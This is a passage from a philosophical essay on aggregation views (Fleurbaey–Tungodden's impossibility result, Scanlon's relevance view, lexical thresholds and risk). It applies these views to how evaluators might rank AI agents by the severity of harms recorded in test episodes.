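Few people would start from a rule this severe, but Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) prove in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* that much milder assumptions imply it. If tiny gains to many well-off people can never justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off person, and if duplicating the population never changes how outcomes rank, then the worst-off person must have full priority, so even a tiny gain to that person would justify a substantial loss to any number of others.

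The theorem concerns lists of well-being levels, one for each person, such as *u* = (*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ) and *v* = (*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ). Here *u* ≽ *v* means "*u* is at least as good as *v*", *u* ≻ *v* means "*u* is better than *v*", and *k*∗*u* means *k* copies of *u*. The conditions below follow Sakamoto's restatement.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | "At least as good as" carries over from one comparison to the next | If *u* ≽ *v* and *v* ≽ *w*, then *u* ≽ *w* |
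| Weak Pareto | An outcome is better if everyone is better off | If *u*ᵢ > *v*ᵢ for every *i*, then *u* ≻ *v* |
| Pigou–Dalton transfer | Moving well-being from a better-off to a worse-off person, without reversing their positions, makes nothing worse | If *v*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ − ε ≥ *v*ⱼ = *u*ⱼ + ε and nobody else changes, then *v* ≽ *u* |
| Replication invariance | Copying everyone the same number of times leaves the comparison as it was | *u* ≽ *v* if and only if *k*∗*u* ≽ *k*∗*v* |
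| Minimal non-aggregation | A big enough gain to a very badly off worst-off person justifies a small enough loss to each of the best off, however many there are | For some θᵣ > θₚ > 0 and α > β > 0, *v* ≽ *u* whenever the worst-off person *i* has *u*ᵢ + α ≤ *v*ᵢ ≤ θₚ, each affected best-off person *j* has *u*ⱼ ≥ θᵣ and *v*ⱼ ≥ *u*ⱼ − β, and nobody else changes |
| Minimal aggregation | In a population of some size, a small enough loss to one person is acceptable if everyone else gains enough | For some *n*, any *u* and *v* of *n* people have γ > δ > 0 such that *v* ≽ *u* whenever *v*ᵢ ≥ *u*ᵢ − δ for one person *i* and *v*ⱼ ≥ *u*ⱼ + γ for everyone else |

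No ranking meets all six conditions. Fleurbaey and colleagues show why with a small example that uses a somewhat stronger form of non-aggregation. In this form, every gain to the worst off, however small, justifies some small enough loss to the best off. The example therefore doesn't need the Pigou–Dalton condition.

1. Take five people with well-being levels of 0, 200, 200, 200 and 200, and compare them with levels of 3, 100, 100, 100 and 100. By the aggregation condition, the list with the 200s is better, since one person is 3 units worse off and everybody else is 100 units better off.
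2. Make a hundred copies of each list. By replication invariance, a hundred people at 0 and 400 people at 200 are still better than a hundred at 3 and 400 at 100.
3. Start again from the hundred at 0 and the 400 at 200. Raise one of the hundred from 0 to 3 and take 1 unit from each of the 400. By the non-aggregation condition, this is an improvement.
4. Repeat the trade for each of the hundred. At the end, a hundred people are at 3 and 400 are at 100, and every trade was an improvement.
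5. The end point is therefore better than the starting point, which contradicts step 2.

The contradiction arises because the best off lose only 1 unit in each trade, but the trade is repeated for every copy of the worst-off person, so their losses add up. If non-aggregation covers only large gains, the contradiction still follows, because the Pigou–Dalton condition allows one large gain to be spread evenly over the copies.

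The problem remains if we drop "better" and ask only which options are permissible. Fleurbaey and colleagues show that if all 101 lists in the example are available, none is permissible. Each trade rules out the list before it, and the aggregation and replication conditions together rule out the last one.

Sakamoto strengthens non-aggregation so that, for every gain to a worse-off person, there is some small loss that any number of better-off people should bear. He adds a Pareto condition that also applies when only one person gains, anonymity, which says that it makes no difference who has which level of well-being, and replication invariance. Only leximin satisfies all four conditions, and it lets the slightest gain to the worst-off person outweigh any loss to people above them. The non-aggregation condition seems no more radical than Scanlon's verdict on Jones, but it leads to this result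 when combined with the other three.

### The theorem applied to test results

All these papers are about the well-being of populations, and none applies the theorem to scores for AI agents. Doing so means treating each episode as a person and the severity of a violation as that person's distance below a common starting level. Real users do not all start equally well off, so this translation fits scores better than it fits the users themselves.

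In the five-person example, with 200 as the starting level, one agent does harm of severity 200 in one episode and none in the other four. The other does harm of severity 197 in one episode and 100 in each of the rest. Nearly everyone would choose the first agent. But suppose an evaluator also accepts a harm of severity 1 in each of any number of clean episodes in exchange for reducing the severity of one of the gravest harms by 3. On a test with a hundred copies of each result, that evaluator has to prefer the second agent, which harms everyone.

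Replication invariance requires that if agent P's record is at least as good as agent Q's, it remains so when every result in both records is duplicated. Any per-episode mean meets this requirement, because the total severity and the number of episodes both double. The worst-case score and leximin also meet it. The requirement covers only exact copies of the same results, so it is compatible with a longer test giving better evidence.

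A mean of severity weights violates non-aggregation, while the worst-case score and leximin violate aggregation. An evaluator who wants to keep both conditions has to look for a flaw in the remaining ones.

### What the ways out give up

One way out is to keep comparing individual complaints, as Scanlon does. In a model that Fleurbaey and colleagues attribute to Thomas Nagel and Scanlon, a person's complaint against an outcome is how much better they would have done under the alternative, with gains to worse-off people counting for more. The better outcome is the one whose largest complaint is smaller. This model satisfies both the aggregation and the non-aggregation condition, but it can rank outcomes in a cycle. If each person's well-being counts as its square root, levels of (1, 1, 15) for three people beat (1, 0, 17), which beat (0, 0, 25), which in turn beat (1, 1, 15). If AI agents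 were ranked this way, there might be no best agent.

The alternative is to drop replication invariance, as the geometric Gini rule does. It gives the best-off person a weight of 1, the next a weight of 2, then 4, 8 and so on, so the worst-off person's weight always exceeds all the others combined. Applied to severities, the rule gives the ten worst episodes of a 1,000-episode test about 99.9 percent of the total weight. Its ranking of two agents can also reverse when every result is duplicated. Suppose one agent does harm of severity 5 in each of two episodes, and another does harm of severity 7 in one and none in the other. The weighted totals are 15 and 14, so the second agent ranks better. With every result duplicated, the totals are 75 and 84, so the first agent ranks better.

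The difficulty remains when weights fall more slowly. Sakamoto examines a rule in which each person's weight is about 1 percent smaller than that of the next worse-off person. In a population of a million, this rule ranks a world where everyone has a well-being of 100 above a world with one person at 90, 999 people at 100 and the other 999,000 at 300.

Sakamoto proposes another rule. It adds up how far each person falls below a poverty line and combines this total with the average well-being of everyone:

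*V* = λ × Σ (*u*ᵢ − θ), over people below θ, + (1 − λ) × (1/*n*) × Σ *u*ᵢ, over everyone

Here θ is the poverty line and λ, between 0 and 1, can depend on the size of the population. The shortfalls enter as a total and everything else as an average. One person's shortfall therefore keeps its full weight as the population grows, while a small loss to each of a million rich people lowers the average only slightly. Sakamoto proves that a rule of this form can satisfy both non-aggregation and a version of aggregation in which a small loss to one person is acceptable if a large enough proportion of the population gains enough. If aggregation instead requires only a fixed number of gainers, it conflicts with non-aggregation even without replication invariance.

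Sakamoto admits that the rule has another drawback. With λ at 0.2 and the line at 0, it ranks an outcome with one person at −100 and everyone else at 200 above an outcome with one person at 0 and everyone else at 100, by a score of about 140 to 80. Capping the value of high levels of well-being would prevent this, but large gains to people who already do well would then count for almost nothing.

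An evaluator could turn the rule into a score by adding half the total severity above a line of 20 to half the mean severity. Agent B's death is 4 units over the line, so B scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.064 = 2.032, where lower is better. A new agent D that exposes a medical file in 600 of its 1,000 episodes has a mean severity of 4.8 and scores 2.4, so B ranks better. If every result is duplicated, B has two deaths and scores 4.032, while D still scores 2.4 and now ranks better. To prevent this reversal, the evaluator would have to shrink the weight on the total as the test grows, which would again average the deaths over all the episodes.

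Fleurbaey and colleagues find replication invariance compelling and doubt that dropping it is a promising solution. They grant, though, that a given degree of inequality may seem more alarming in a larger population, where it leaves more people badly off. For an agent, the natural population size is the number of times people will use it. An evaluator could scale every record to that number before scoring, so that the length of the test didn't matter. B would then rank above D for a company that plans a thousand runs and below D for one that plans two thousand, although both companies would see one death for every 600 exposed files.

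## The view that only comparably serious harms add up

On the relevance view, which follows Scanlon's suggestion, numbers matter only when the lesser harm is serious enough to be relevant to the greater one.

### The rule and two worked comparisons

Voorhoeve turned this idea into a rule, which Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, quotes in full. In outline, a rescuer who follows it takes four steps:

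1. Give a claim to everyone with something at stake. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it.
2. Find the strongest competing claim.
3. Drop every claim that is too weak relative to that one.
4. Add up the remaining claims on each side, weighted by strength, and help the side with the larger total.

In a choice between agents, the people an agent would harm have claims against its use, and the agent with the larger total of relevant claims against it ranks worse. Suppose the strength of a claim is the severity weight of the harm, which ignores how badly off the victim already was, and a harm is relevant to a greater one if its weight is at least a tenth as large. If a death has a weight of 24, an exposed medical file 8 and a misleading reply 1, then the exposed file is relevant to the death, and the misleading reply is relevant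 to the exposed file but not to the death.

On this view, agent A ranks better than agent B. The person who dies because of B has the strongest claim, and the harms from A's 900 misleading replies are too minor to count against that claim. A would therefore still rank better if it had misled a million users.

Agent B ranks better than agent C. C's 12 exposed files are relevant to the death and together weigh 96, compared with 24 for B. B's 40 misleading replies may also count, since they are relevant to exposed files though not to a death. Counting them would raise B's total to 64, which is still less than 96.

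The relevance view thus gives the same verdict as the worst-case score on A and B, and the same verdict as the weighted sum on B and C. Both verdicts seem reasonable, but combined with the comparison of C and A they form a cycle.

Both verdicts depend on setting the cut-off at a tenth. If the cut-off is 1/24 or lower, every harm in the example is relevant to every other, and B beats A and C, as it does on a weighted sum. If it is above 1/3, no lesser harm is relevant to a death, and B loses to both, as it does on the worst-case score. An evaluator therefore has to justify the cut-off as well as the weights.

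### Why a lesser harm might not count

Zhang criticizes Scanlon for not explaining what makes one harm relevant to another. Zhang also asks how Scanlon can count even relevant harms, given his rule that only individuals' objections matter. Scanlon later wrote that the part of his book on aggregation seemed to him the least satisfactory.

Kamm appeals to respect. Her Principle of Irrelevant Utilities holds that some gains and losses are too small to count when someone else has much more at stake. In her example, a rescuer can either save one person's life or save another's and also spare a third person a sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat should not settle who lives. According to Tomlin, she also thinks it would be disrespectful to help people facing paraplegia instead of someone who is dying, but not to help people facing quadriplegia instead. Voorhoeve considers paraplegia serious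 enough to weigh against death, so even the view's leading defenders disagree about the cut-off.

Voorhoeve's test of what people could decently want for themselves gives a reason to have a cut-off. Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, points out that when one life competes with many headaches, the test leads everyone, including the headache sufferers, to favor saving the life. When a life competes with many cases of paraplegia, people may reasonably disagree, and the rescuer has to weigh their claims.

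Zhang explains how someone who rejects adding up harms can still accept a rule that counts people. On such a view, a rule can be justified only by the reasons of single individuals. Zhang argues that each individual has a strong personal reason, based on an ideal of equal consideration, to want a rule that takes numbers into account. This answers the charge that the relevance view is incoherent from the start, but it does not by itself show which harms to compare with which.

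Steuwer considers two ways of weighting harms so that all of them add up but headaches never outweigh a death, and both have problems. If a death has infinite weight, one death weighs as much as two, and no number of people losing their legs can outweigh a single death. The other way is to let the total weight of each kind of harm approach a ceiling as the number of victims grows, with the ceiling for headaches below the weight of one death. Serious harms would then have a ceiling too, so once enough people faced a severe disability, sparing one more of them would count for less than relieving a headache.

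### What "close enough" means

Brown (2019), in *Is close enough good enough?*, calls this position the Close Enough View. On this view, adding up harms is permissible if and only if the conflicting harms are sufficiently similar. Brown surveys a range of formally precise versions, shows some of their problems, and proposes a new version meant to avoid them.

Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, uses a simple version for choices between two options, *x* and *y*. Let *w*ᵢ(*x*) be person *i*'s well-being if the rescuer chooses *x*. The harm that *x* does to *i* is what *i* loses compared with *y*, or zero if *i* loses nothing:

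*h*ᵢ(*x*) = max{*w*ᵢ(*y*) − *w*ᵢ(*x*), 0}

A harm under *x* counts if it is greater than, or close enough to, the greatest harm anyone would suffer under *y*. The rescuer chooses the option with the smaller total of harms that count. Kowalczyk does not specify what "close enough" means. The cut-off of a tenth is one way to define it, so that *h*ᵢ(*x*) counts if it is at least a tenth of the largest *h*ⱼ(*y*).

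Instead of using a ratio, an evaluator could treat two harms as comparable only if their weights differ by no more than 10 points. An exposed file would then be too far from a death (24 − 8 = 16), and C would rank better than B. One advantage of ratios is that they stay the same if the evaluator multiplies every weight by ten, while the gaps would grow.

On either measure, two harms can each be close enough to a third without being close enough to each other. With a cut-off of a tenth, a misleading reply is close enough to an exposed file, and an exposed file to a death, but a misleading reply is not close enough to a death. Most of the view's problems with choices involving more than two levels of harm come from this.

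### Adding a third group

Tomlin describes a choice between saving ten people from a severe impairment and saving a hundred people from a mild one. Mild impairments are relevant to severe ones, and a hundred mild ones outweigh ten severe ones, so the rescuer should help the hundred. Now suppose the rescuer could instead save one dying person. Mild impairments are not relevant to death, so they no longer count. Ten severe impairments outweigh the death, so the rescuer should now help the ten. Adding the option to save the dying person changes which of the other two groups the rescuer should help, although the rescuer does not take that option.

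Voorhoeve and Kamm reply that the dying person does change the situation. Letting that person die would be disrespectful to them if it prevented only mild impairments, but not if it prevented severe ones. Tomlin finds this convincing, and it is a good reply. The rescuer now owes the dying person an explanation, and pointing to mild impairments alone would not be good enough.

Tomlin is less sure that the view works for a hospital with a fixed budget, which can treat some patients from every group. Suppose it can save a dying patient cheaply, treat severe impairments at great expense, and treat a very large number of mild impairments cheaply. If the administrators ignore every claim that is too weak compared with death, they will save the dying patient and spend the rest on the severe impairments. But they would do more good by saving the dying patient and spending the rest on the mild impairments.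 A developer with limited time to repair an agent's faults has the same problem, but a company choosing between two agents does not.

### Groups with different harms

Tomlin's main objection concerns groups whose members face different harms. Voorhoeve's rule measures each claim against the strongest competing claim, and Tomlin sees two ways to read this. He uses "anchor" for the claim that others are measured against. Under Anchor by Competition, a claim counts if it is close enough to the strongest claim on the other side. Under Anchor by Strength, it must be close enough to the strongest claim on either side. The two readings give the same result when everyone in a group faces the same harm, as in the usual examples.

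Tomlin's cases use death, severe impairment and mild impairment, but the same problems can arise with the agents' three levels of severity. The table compares agent B with a new hypothetical agent, E, which exposes four people's medical files. It also shows what would happen if B or E had a slightly different record.

| B's record | E's record | Anchor by Competition | Anchor by Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
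| 1 death | 4 files | B 24, E 32: B better | B 24, E 32: B better |
| 1 death, 40 replies | 4 files, 900 replies | B 64, E 32: E better | B 24, E 32: B better |
| 40 replies | 4 files | B 40, E 32: E better | B 40, E 32: E better |
| 1 death, 40 replies | 4 files | B 64, E 32: E better | B 24, E 32: B better |

The top two rows show the problem with Anchor by Competition. B starts ahead, but E moves ahead after B misleads 40 users and E misleads 900. B's misleading replies count because E's worst harm is an exposed file, while E's do not count because B's worst harm is a death. In Tomlin's version, one person with a mild impairment joins the dying person's side and a billion such people join the other, yet the one person changes the outcome. This violates the principle that equally strong claims should get equal weight in the decision, which he calls Equal Consideration for Equal Claims.

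The bottom two rows show that Anchor by Strength is worse, at least for scoring agents. B ranks behind E if it only misleads 40 users, but ahead of E if it also causes a death, because the misleading replies then stop counting. Tomlin imagines a lifeboat crew on their way to save a hundred people from mild impairments rather than ten people from severe ones. When the crew learn that someone in the larger group is dying, their ethics advisor tells them to turn around and save the ten instead. This violates what he calls the Principle of Addition, that adding a claim to a group cannot make the group less worth saving.

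The appeal to respect does not help here, since the dying person would rather have the others in the group count.

Tomlin also tries two rules that treat harms of the same kind alike on both sides. Under one, a kind of harm that does not count on one side does not count on the other. Suppose E exposes four files and misleads one user, while B gives 40 misleading replies. B ranks behind E, with 40 points of harm to E's 33. If B also causes a death, E's misleading reply no longer counts, so B's do not count either, and B moves ahead of E with 24 points to 32.

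Under the other rule, a kind of harm that counts on one side counts on both. Suppose B has caused a death and misled nobody, so it ranks behind A, which has given 900 misleading replies. If B then misleads one user, that reply counts because A's misleading replies are equally serious, and A's 900 replies must then count too. B now has 25 against A's 900, so it ranks ahead of A even though its behavior has become worse.

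Tomlin suspects that no rule of this kind can satisfy both principles. Equal claims can get unequal weight if different claims have different anchors, and adding a claim to a group can weaken that group's case if all claims have the same anchor. He was prepared to accept the relevance view before he worked through these cases, but then gave it up.

### Horton's dilemma

Tomlin and Aart van Gils later proposed a version in which the rescuer offsets claims against one another in turn, instead of applying a single test to the whole choice. Two claims can offset each other only if they are close enough. In *Always Aggregate* (2018), Horton raised a dilemma for partially aggregative views generally, including views of this kind.

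Agents A and B can illustrate the first horn. A ranks better than B because of the death. Suppose that A then exposes four medical files and B exposes ten. An evaluator who offsets the gravest harms first proceeds as follows:

1. Three of A's exposed files offset B's death, since 3 × 8 = 24.
2. A's fourth file offsets one of B's ten, which leaves B with nine files and 40 misleading replies, a total of 112.
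3. A's 900 misleading replies are relevant to exposed files, so they count, and 900 is more than 112.
4. A now ranks worse than B.

B has moved ahead of A by exposing more files than A did. *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma* (Hart, 2025) describes a case that is even harder to accept. A hospital director sends resources to a ward with one dying patient instead of a second ward with a thousand patients who will each lose a finger. Then a hundred patients facing paraplegia join the first ward, and five who will each lose a limb join the second. On some versions of the relevance view, the director should now send the resources to the second ward.

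The second horn concerns combining separate choices. Suppose agents F and G each do two jobs for the same company.

| | Agent F | Agent G | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 1 death (24) | 4 exposed files (32) | F |
| Second job | 10 exposed files (80) | 100 misleading replies (100) | F |
| Both jobs together | 1 death, 10 exposed files (104) | 4 exposed files (32); the replies do not count | G |

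F is better at each job, but G is better overall. When the evaluator combines the jobs, G's misleading replies are weighed against a death as well as exposed files, and they are not serious enough to count against a death. A weighted sum would put F ahead in all three rows, by 104 to 132 overall.

### Steuwer's and Hart's replies

Steuwer's solution combines a local test with a global one. Under the local test, claims can offset each other only if they are close enough in strength to be relevant to each other. Under the global test, a person with a strong claim can veto counting any kind of harm that is irrelevant to that claim, if counting it would mean they are not rescued.

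This deals with the cases above. When A and B are compared after both have exposed files, B's victim vetoes the misleading replies, and A stays ahead by 32 to 104. When B and E are compared, the person who dies because of B has no reason to veto B's 40 misleading replies, because they count on that person's side. E stays ahead, and B no longer gains by causing a death.

But in other cases, Steuwer's rule still lets an agent gain by behaving worse. Suppose B and E each cause one more death, and B also misleads one more user. E now has a victim who can veto the misleading replies. Without those replies, B has two deaths (48) and E has a death and four exposed files (56), so B moves ahead even though it has added more harm than E. Steuwer accepts that adding the same strong claim to both sides can reverse a verdict, because the addition changes what the rescuer can say to the people who lose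 out. This reasoning is less convincing when one side also gets extra harm. Hart also thinks Steuwer's view faces a version of the dilemma's first horn.

Hart's own rule, Match by Closeness, has the rescuer match each claim, where possible, with the relevant claims closest to it in strength. When B and E each cause another death, the evaluator matches one death with the other, and E's four files with 32 of B's 41 misleading replies. That leaves a death and nine misleading replies against B, so E still ranks above B. When A and B both expose files, the evaluator matches A's four files with four of B's ten, and A's misleading replies with B's replies and its six remaining files. A has 812 misleading replies left, but these cannot compete with the death B caused, so A still ranks above B.

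The rule also lets the rescuer give people better explanations. A person who will become paraplegic can more easily accept the rescuer's choice if it prevented other cases of paraplegia than if it saved fingers. Hart presents the rule only as a sketch and leaves further objections for other work. Still, the rule handles these cases. If it holds up in general, a partially aggregative view can avoid the first horn of the dilemma.

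Neither Steuwer nor Hart can avoid the second horn, and both argue that no partially aggregative view can. For example, if the evaluator compares the death F caused with G's 100 misleading replies, and F's ten files with G's four, G comes out better in both comparisons. If the evaluator pairs the same harms by job, F comes out better in both. So whichever agent is ranked better overall, the other comes out better in every comparison under one of the two pairings.

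Hart argues that this is to be expected. A bookend is worth more with its partner, and a football team can win although each of its players is weaker than their counterpart on the other team. On the relevance view, harms also affect one another, because the presence of a death determines whether misleading replies count. He considers this reversal more acceptable than the one on the first horn, where B moved ahead by adding ten exposed files while A added only four of the same kind. When the company combines the two jobs, neither agent's additions are worse in every way, since G's harms on the second job are more numerous and F's are more severe.

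Horton had used a case about buttons to argue that the second horn is absurd. A rescuer presses one of two buttons on the left and one of two on the right, and each button saves a different group. If the view were right, which groups the rescuer should save could depend on whether their arms were long enough to press a button on each side at once. Hart replies that the timing of the choices doesn't matter, only whether one limits the other. If saving one group on the left rules out saving a particular group on the right, the rescuer faces one choice, regardless of arm length.

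This answers the point about timing, but part of Horton's objection remains. If the company can choose an agent for each job independently, then on Hart's account it should choose F for both. Yet it could have chosen G for both, which the view ranks above F for both when these are the only two options. The second horn does not refute the relevance view, but it is a more serious problem than the examples of bookends and football teams suggest.

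### Three islands in the fog

Hart and Steuwer discuss harms that the rescuer knows will happen, while Kowalczyk's puzzle arises when the rescuer does not know which people they can reach. A ship carries medicine that three islands need. Without it, the only person on the small island will die, a thousand people on the middle island will each lose an arm, and a million people on the large island will each lose a finger. Lost arms are relevant to death and lost fingers to lost arms, but lost fingers are not relevant to death. On this view, a rescuer choosing between two islands should choose the middle one over the small one, the large one over the middle one, and the small one over the large one.

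Because of dense fog, the captain knows only that the ship is in one of three positions, each equally likely:

- near the small island, with the middle one farther away but within reach
- near the middle island, with the large one farther away but within reach
- near the large island, with the small one farther away but within reach

Islanders who wait longer for help suffer some stress. The relevance view favors the more distant island in each position, so it seems the captain should head there even without knowing the position. But every islander has a one-in-three chance of rescue whichever policy the captain follows, and they avoid the stress if the captain always heads for the nearer island. The nearer island is therefore the better choice from each islander's point of view.

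Someone who accepts the relevance view must therefore reject at least one of three attractive principles. The first is that if an action is right in every possible situation, it is right when nobody knows which situation is real. The second is that nobody should choose an option that gives everyone worse prospects. The third is that a chance of a better outcome is better than an equal chance of a worse one. Unlike Horton's argument from risk, the puzzle does not depend on the assumption that people would accept some risk for a better outcome.

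Kowalczyk shows that defenders of the view can make either choice. They can calculate each person's expected harm first and then ask which expected harms are relevant, in which case the captain should head for the nearer island. Or they can decide which harms are relevant in each possible situation and then take the average, in which case the captain should head for the more distant one. A company choosing an agent can likewise compare either the risks to each user or the harms in each possible record.

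Steuwer's and Hart's rules do not specify which version the captain should use. The nearer island seems the better choice because the captain could justify it to every islander, but choosing it means giving up the verdict that the relevance view supports wherever the ship might be.

### What this means for scores

On the relevance view, how much an agent's violation counts depends on which other agent it is compared with. A's 900 misleading replies add nothing to its total in a comparison with B, whose worst violation is a death, but they add 900 in a comparison with E, whose worst violation is an exposed file. Under Anchor by Competition, B's total is 24 if E's worst violation is a death and 64 if it is an exposed file. So an evaluator can say which of two agents is better, but cannot give each agent a number that holds for every comparison. Ranking ten agents would take 45 separate comparisons,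 and these might not produce a consistent order.

The ranking of two agents can also depend on whether their jobs are scored separately or together. F ranks above G on each of the two jobs, but G ranks above F when the jobs are combined. Anyone applying the relevance view therefore has to decide which harms to compare together before seeing the results.

An evaluator can get one number per agent by comparing every harm with a death, even if no agent caused one. A would then score 0, B 24 and C 96. But this is just a weighted sum in which misleading replies have a weight of zero, so A would tie with an agent that harmed nobody.

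## Lexical thresholds and the problem of small risks

A lexical threshold stays at the same severity whichever agents an evaluator compares, unlike the cut-off on the relevance view. Harms above the threshold add up with one another, as do harms below it, so an evaluator can use the same two totals to describe an agent in every comparison.

### Ordered pairs

An agent's record is an ordered pair (*g*, *l*), where *g* is the number of grave violations and *l* is the total weight of the lesser ones. An agent with the record (*g*₁, *l*₁) is worse than one with the record (*g*₂, *l*₂) if *g*₁ > *g*₂, or if *g*₁ = *g*₂ and *l*₁ > *l*₂. Dictionaries order words the same way. "Azure" comes before "badge" because *a* comes before *b*, and later letters matter only when the earlier ones match. Smith (2025) notes in *How to Model Lexical Priority* that Rawls introduced the term "lexical priority" when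 discussing how to reconcile competing principles of justice.

Agent A's pair is (0, 900), B's is (1, 40) and C's is (0, 96). C ranks best, then A, then B, the same order the tiered score gave. Ranking by pairs like these can never produce a cycle, unlike the comparisons on the relevance view.

No finite weight reproduces this order if the number of lesser harms has no limit, because enough lesser harms will always add up to more than that weight. A large weight can reproduce the order in a test of limited size. If 1,000 episodes contain at most one violation each, the lesser violations weigh at most 8,000 in total, so a weight of 8,001 for a death gives exactly the same order as the pairs. But in a test of 10,000 episodes, the same weight makes 1,100 exposed medical files, which weigh 8,800, count as worse than one death.

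Giving death infinite weight also fails, because it makes every risk of death equally bad. Smith imagines a doctor with three medicines that would all cure a patient, but that have a 0.2, a 0.01 and a 0.00000001 chance of killing the patient. If death is infinitely bad, the expected harm of all three is infinite, and the doctor may prescribe any of them. With ordered pairs, the expected harms are (0.2, 0), (0.01, 0) and (0.00000001, 0), and the doctor has to choose the safest. Smith therefore suggests that a headache has moral significance only once people have taken appropriate precautions against deaths, rather than that a death is infinitely worse than a headache.

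Anyone who uses the pairs has to give up continuity, a standard axiom of decision theory. It requires that if no harm is better than a headache and a headache is better than a death, some gamble between no harm and death is exactly as good as the headache. With the pairs, every such gamble is worse than the headache, however small the chance of death. Smith doesn't think the axiom is obviously true, and many people would agree that they should never risk something terrible for a trivial benefit.

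### Why death might lie above the line

Dorsey (2009), in *Headaches, Lives and Value*, bases the threshold between minor and grave harms on what makes a life go well. People have what he calls deliberative projects, such as bringing up children or mastering a craft, which unify their activities over many years. Death ends these projects, while a headache takes away only momentary goods. Dorsey thinks these losses differ in kind, so no number of momentary losses amounts to the loss of a project.

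Dorsey appeals partly to what people themselves value. Someone may regard a project as worth however many headaches it causes them. He admits that this doesn't quite establish lexical priority, which also requires that they would never trade the project away, even in circumstances they don't actually face.

Critics object that any cut-off is arbitrary, because the harms just above it are hardly worse than those just below. Dorsey has a better answer than someone who merely picks a severity of 20 out of 24, because he can say what the graver harms destroy. But his criterion does not give a sharp line, and he grants that the idea of an element that shapes a whole life is vague. Paralysis would end a dancer's career but might leave a novelist's work intact. If paralysis falls below the line, no number of people facing paralysis can outweigh one death, a conclusion most people reject. If it falls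 above the line because it ends some people's projects, an exposed medical file may belong there too, since it can end a career or a marriage.

Vague boundaries are common and usually harmless because little depends on the borderline cases, but a lexical threshold can make the ranking depend heavily on them. If the evaluator moves exposed files above the threshold and keeps their weight of 8 against 24 for a death, the pairs become (0, 900) for A, (24, 40) for B and (96, 0) for C. C falls from first place to last, although its behavior has not changed.

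### When any difference in risk decides

The pairs so far describe what happened in a test, but someone choosing an agent for future use also has to consider what it might do. Suppose agent H causes a death in one episode out of 10,000 on average and misleads a user in half of its episodes. Agent J misleads nobody, but its death rate is higher than H's by one death per billion episodes. The expected pairs per episode are (0.0001, 0.5) for H and (0.000100001, 0) for J, so H ranks better. Over a billion episodes, H would cause about 100,000 deaths and mislead users about 500 million times, while J would cause about 100,001 deaths and mislead nobody.

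Someone who believes in a lexical threshold can accept this result, since they think one death is worse than 500 million misleading replies. A harder implication to accept is that the lesser harms would almost never affect the ranking. A and C tied on deaths only because neither caused a death in 1,000 episodes. Their true death rates almost certainly differ, if only in the ninth decimal place, and even a difference that small would decide the ranking, though no practical test could detect it.

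*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) shows how demanding the same policy would be in ordinary life. Almost any action has some chance of breaking a promise that the person has forgotten, so a rule against ever risking a broken promise, whatever the benefits, would forbid almost everything. Similarly, someone who thinks great art is worth more than any amount of ordinary welfare would have to give all their charitable donations to art, because almost any pupil has some chance of producing a masterpiece.

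We could instead give grave harms priority only when they are certain, but almost no harm is certain, so the priority would almost never apply. Huemer concludes that the remaining option is a probability cut-off between zero and certainty.

### Small risks that add up

Suppose the evaluator treats any chance of a death below 1 in 1,000 per episode as zero. H and J then tie on deaths, and J ranks better because it misleads nobody. Most people would probably prefer that ranking. But a death still becomes likely if people use the agents often enough. If the episodes are independent, the chance of at least one death in *n* episodes is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

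| Episodes | Chance of at least one death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

Now suppose a developer repairs H so that it never causes a death and misleads only one user in 1,000 episodes. J still ranks better, because it misleads nobody and the evaluator ignores its small risk of causing a death. Over 10,000 episodes, J has a 63 percent chance of killing someone, while the repaired H would waste a few minutes of about ten people's time. This ranking conflicts with the view that a death outweighs any number of misleading replies.

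The evaluator could apply the cut-off to all the planned episodes together. Ten episodes with J carry a combined risk just under 1 in 1,000, and eleven carry a risk just over it, so the repaired H would rank above J once the plan reached eleven episodes. If a company plans 10,000 episodes, the combined risk is far above the cut-off, and the difference of one in a billion again determines the choice between J and the original H.

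Huemer argues that any such cut-off leads to paradox. If a person may do each of two things whether or not they do the other, it seems that they may do both. But with a cut-off, each action can carry an acceptable risk while the pair carries a forbidden one. The problem arises in criminal courts, which could never punish anyone if they required absolute certainty of guilt. If they accept less, they will eventually punish innocent people, and everyone involved knows it. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, argues that it is inconsistent to refuse to sacrifice a life to cure many headaches while accepting a tiny risk of death to cure one person's headache, since taking that risk enough times makes a death likely.

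It is also hard to explain why large benefits can outweigh a small risk but not a greater one. Barrington's *Deontological decision theory* (2022) points out that if some amount of good outweighs a small risk, a larger amount should seemingly outweigh a larger risk. An evaluator can avoid this conclusion by putting a cap on the total weight of headaches, like the one Steuwer considers. If a death weighs 1 and the cap is 0.1, enough headaches can outweigh a 6 percent chance of death, but no number can outweigh a 10 percent chance. However, each headache then counts for less than the one before, and Smith objects that this values different people's well-being differently. The risks also still accumulate, so enough headaches can outweigh either of two separate 6 percent risks but not both together.

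### The corridor and the islands

Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that risk defeats every partially aggregative view, and thinks the only plausible response is to accept the additive view. Wu sets out the argument with a corridor that has, say, a million rooms on each side. Each room on the left contains someone with a headache, and the room opposite contains someone else. Between each pair of rooms is a button that cures the headache and gives the person on the right one of a million lottery tickets. At the end of the corridor, somebody draws a ticket at random, and whoever holds it dies.

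1. A person may cure one headache at a one-in-a-million risk to somebody else's life, as people do when they drive to buy aspirin for a friend.
2. Pressing any one button is the same kind of choice, so they may press each button.
3. If they may press each button, they may press them all.
4. Pressing them all has the same result as a single act that cures a million headaches and kills one person, so they may perform that act.
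5. But they may not perform that act, because no number of headaches outweighs a death.

Someone who strictly ranks any grave harm above any number of minor ones can avoid this problem by refusing to press the first button, but they would then also have to refuse to drive to the pharmacy, because driving carries a small risk of killing someone.

Wu replies that partially aggregative views face the same kind of problem even in cases that involve no risk. He imagines a rescuer who would save 20 arms rather than one life, 20 fingers rather than one arm, and a life rather than any number of fingers. On each of three successive days, the rescuer can save one of two groups on different islands.

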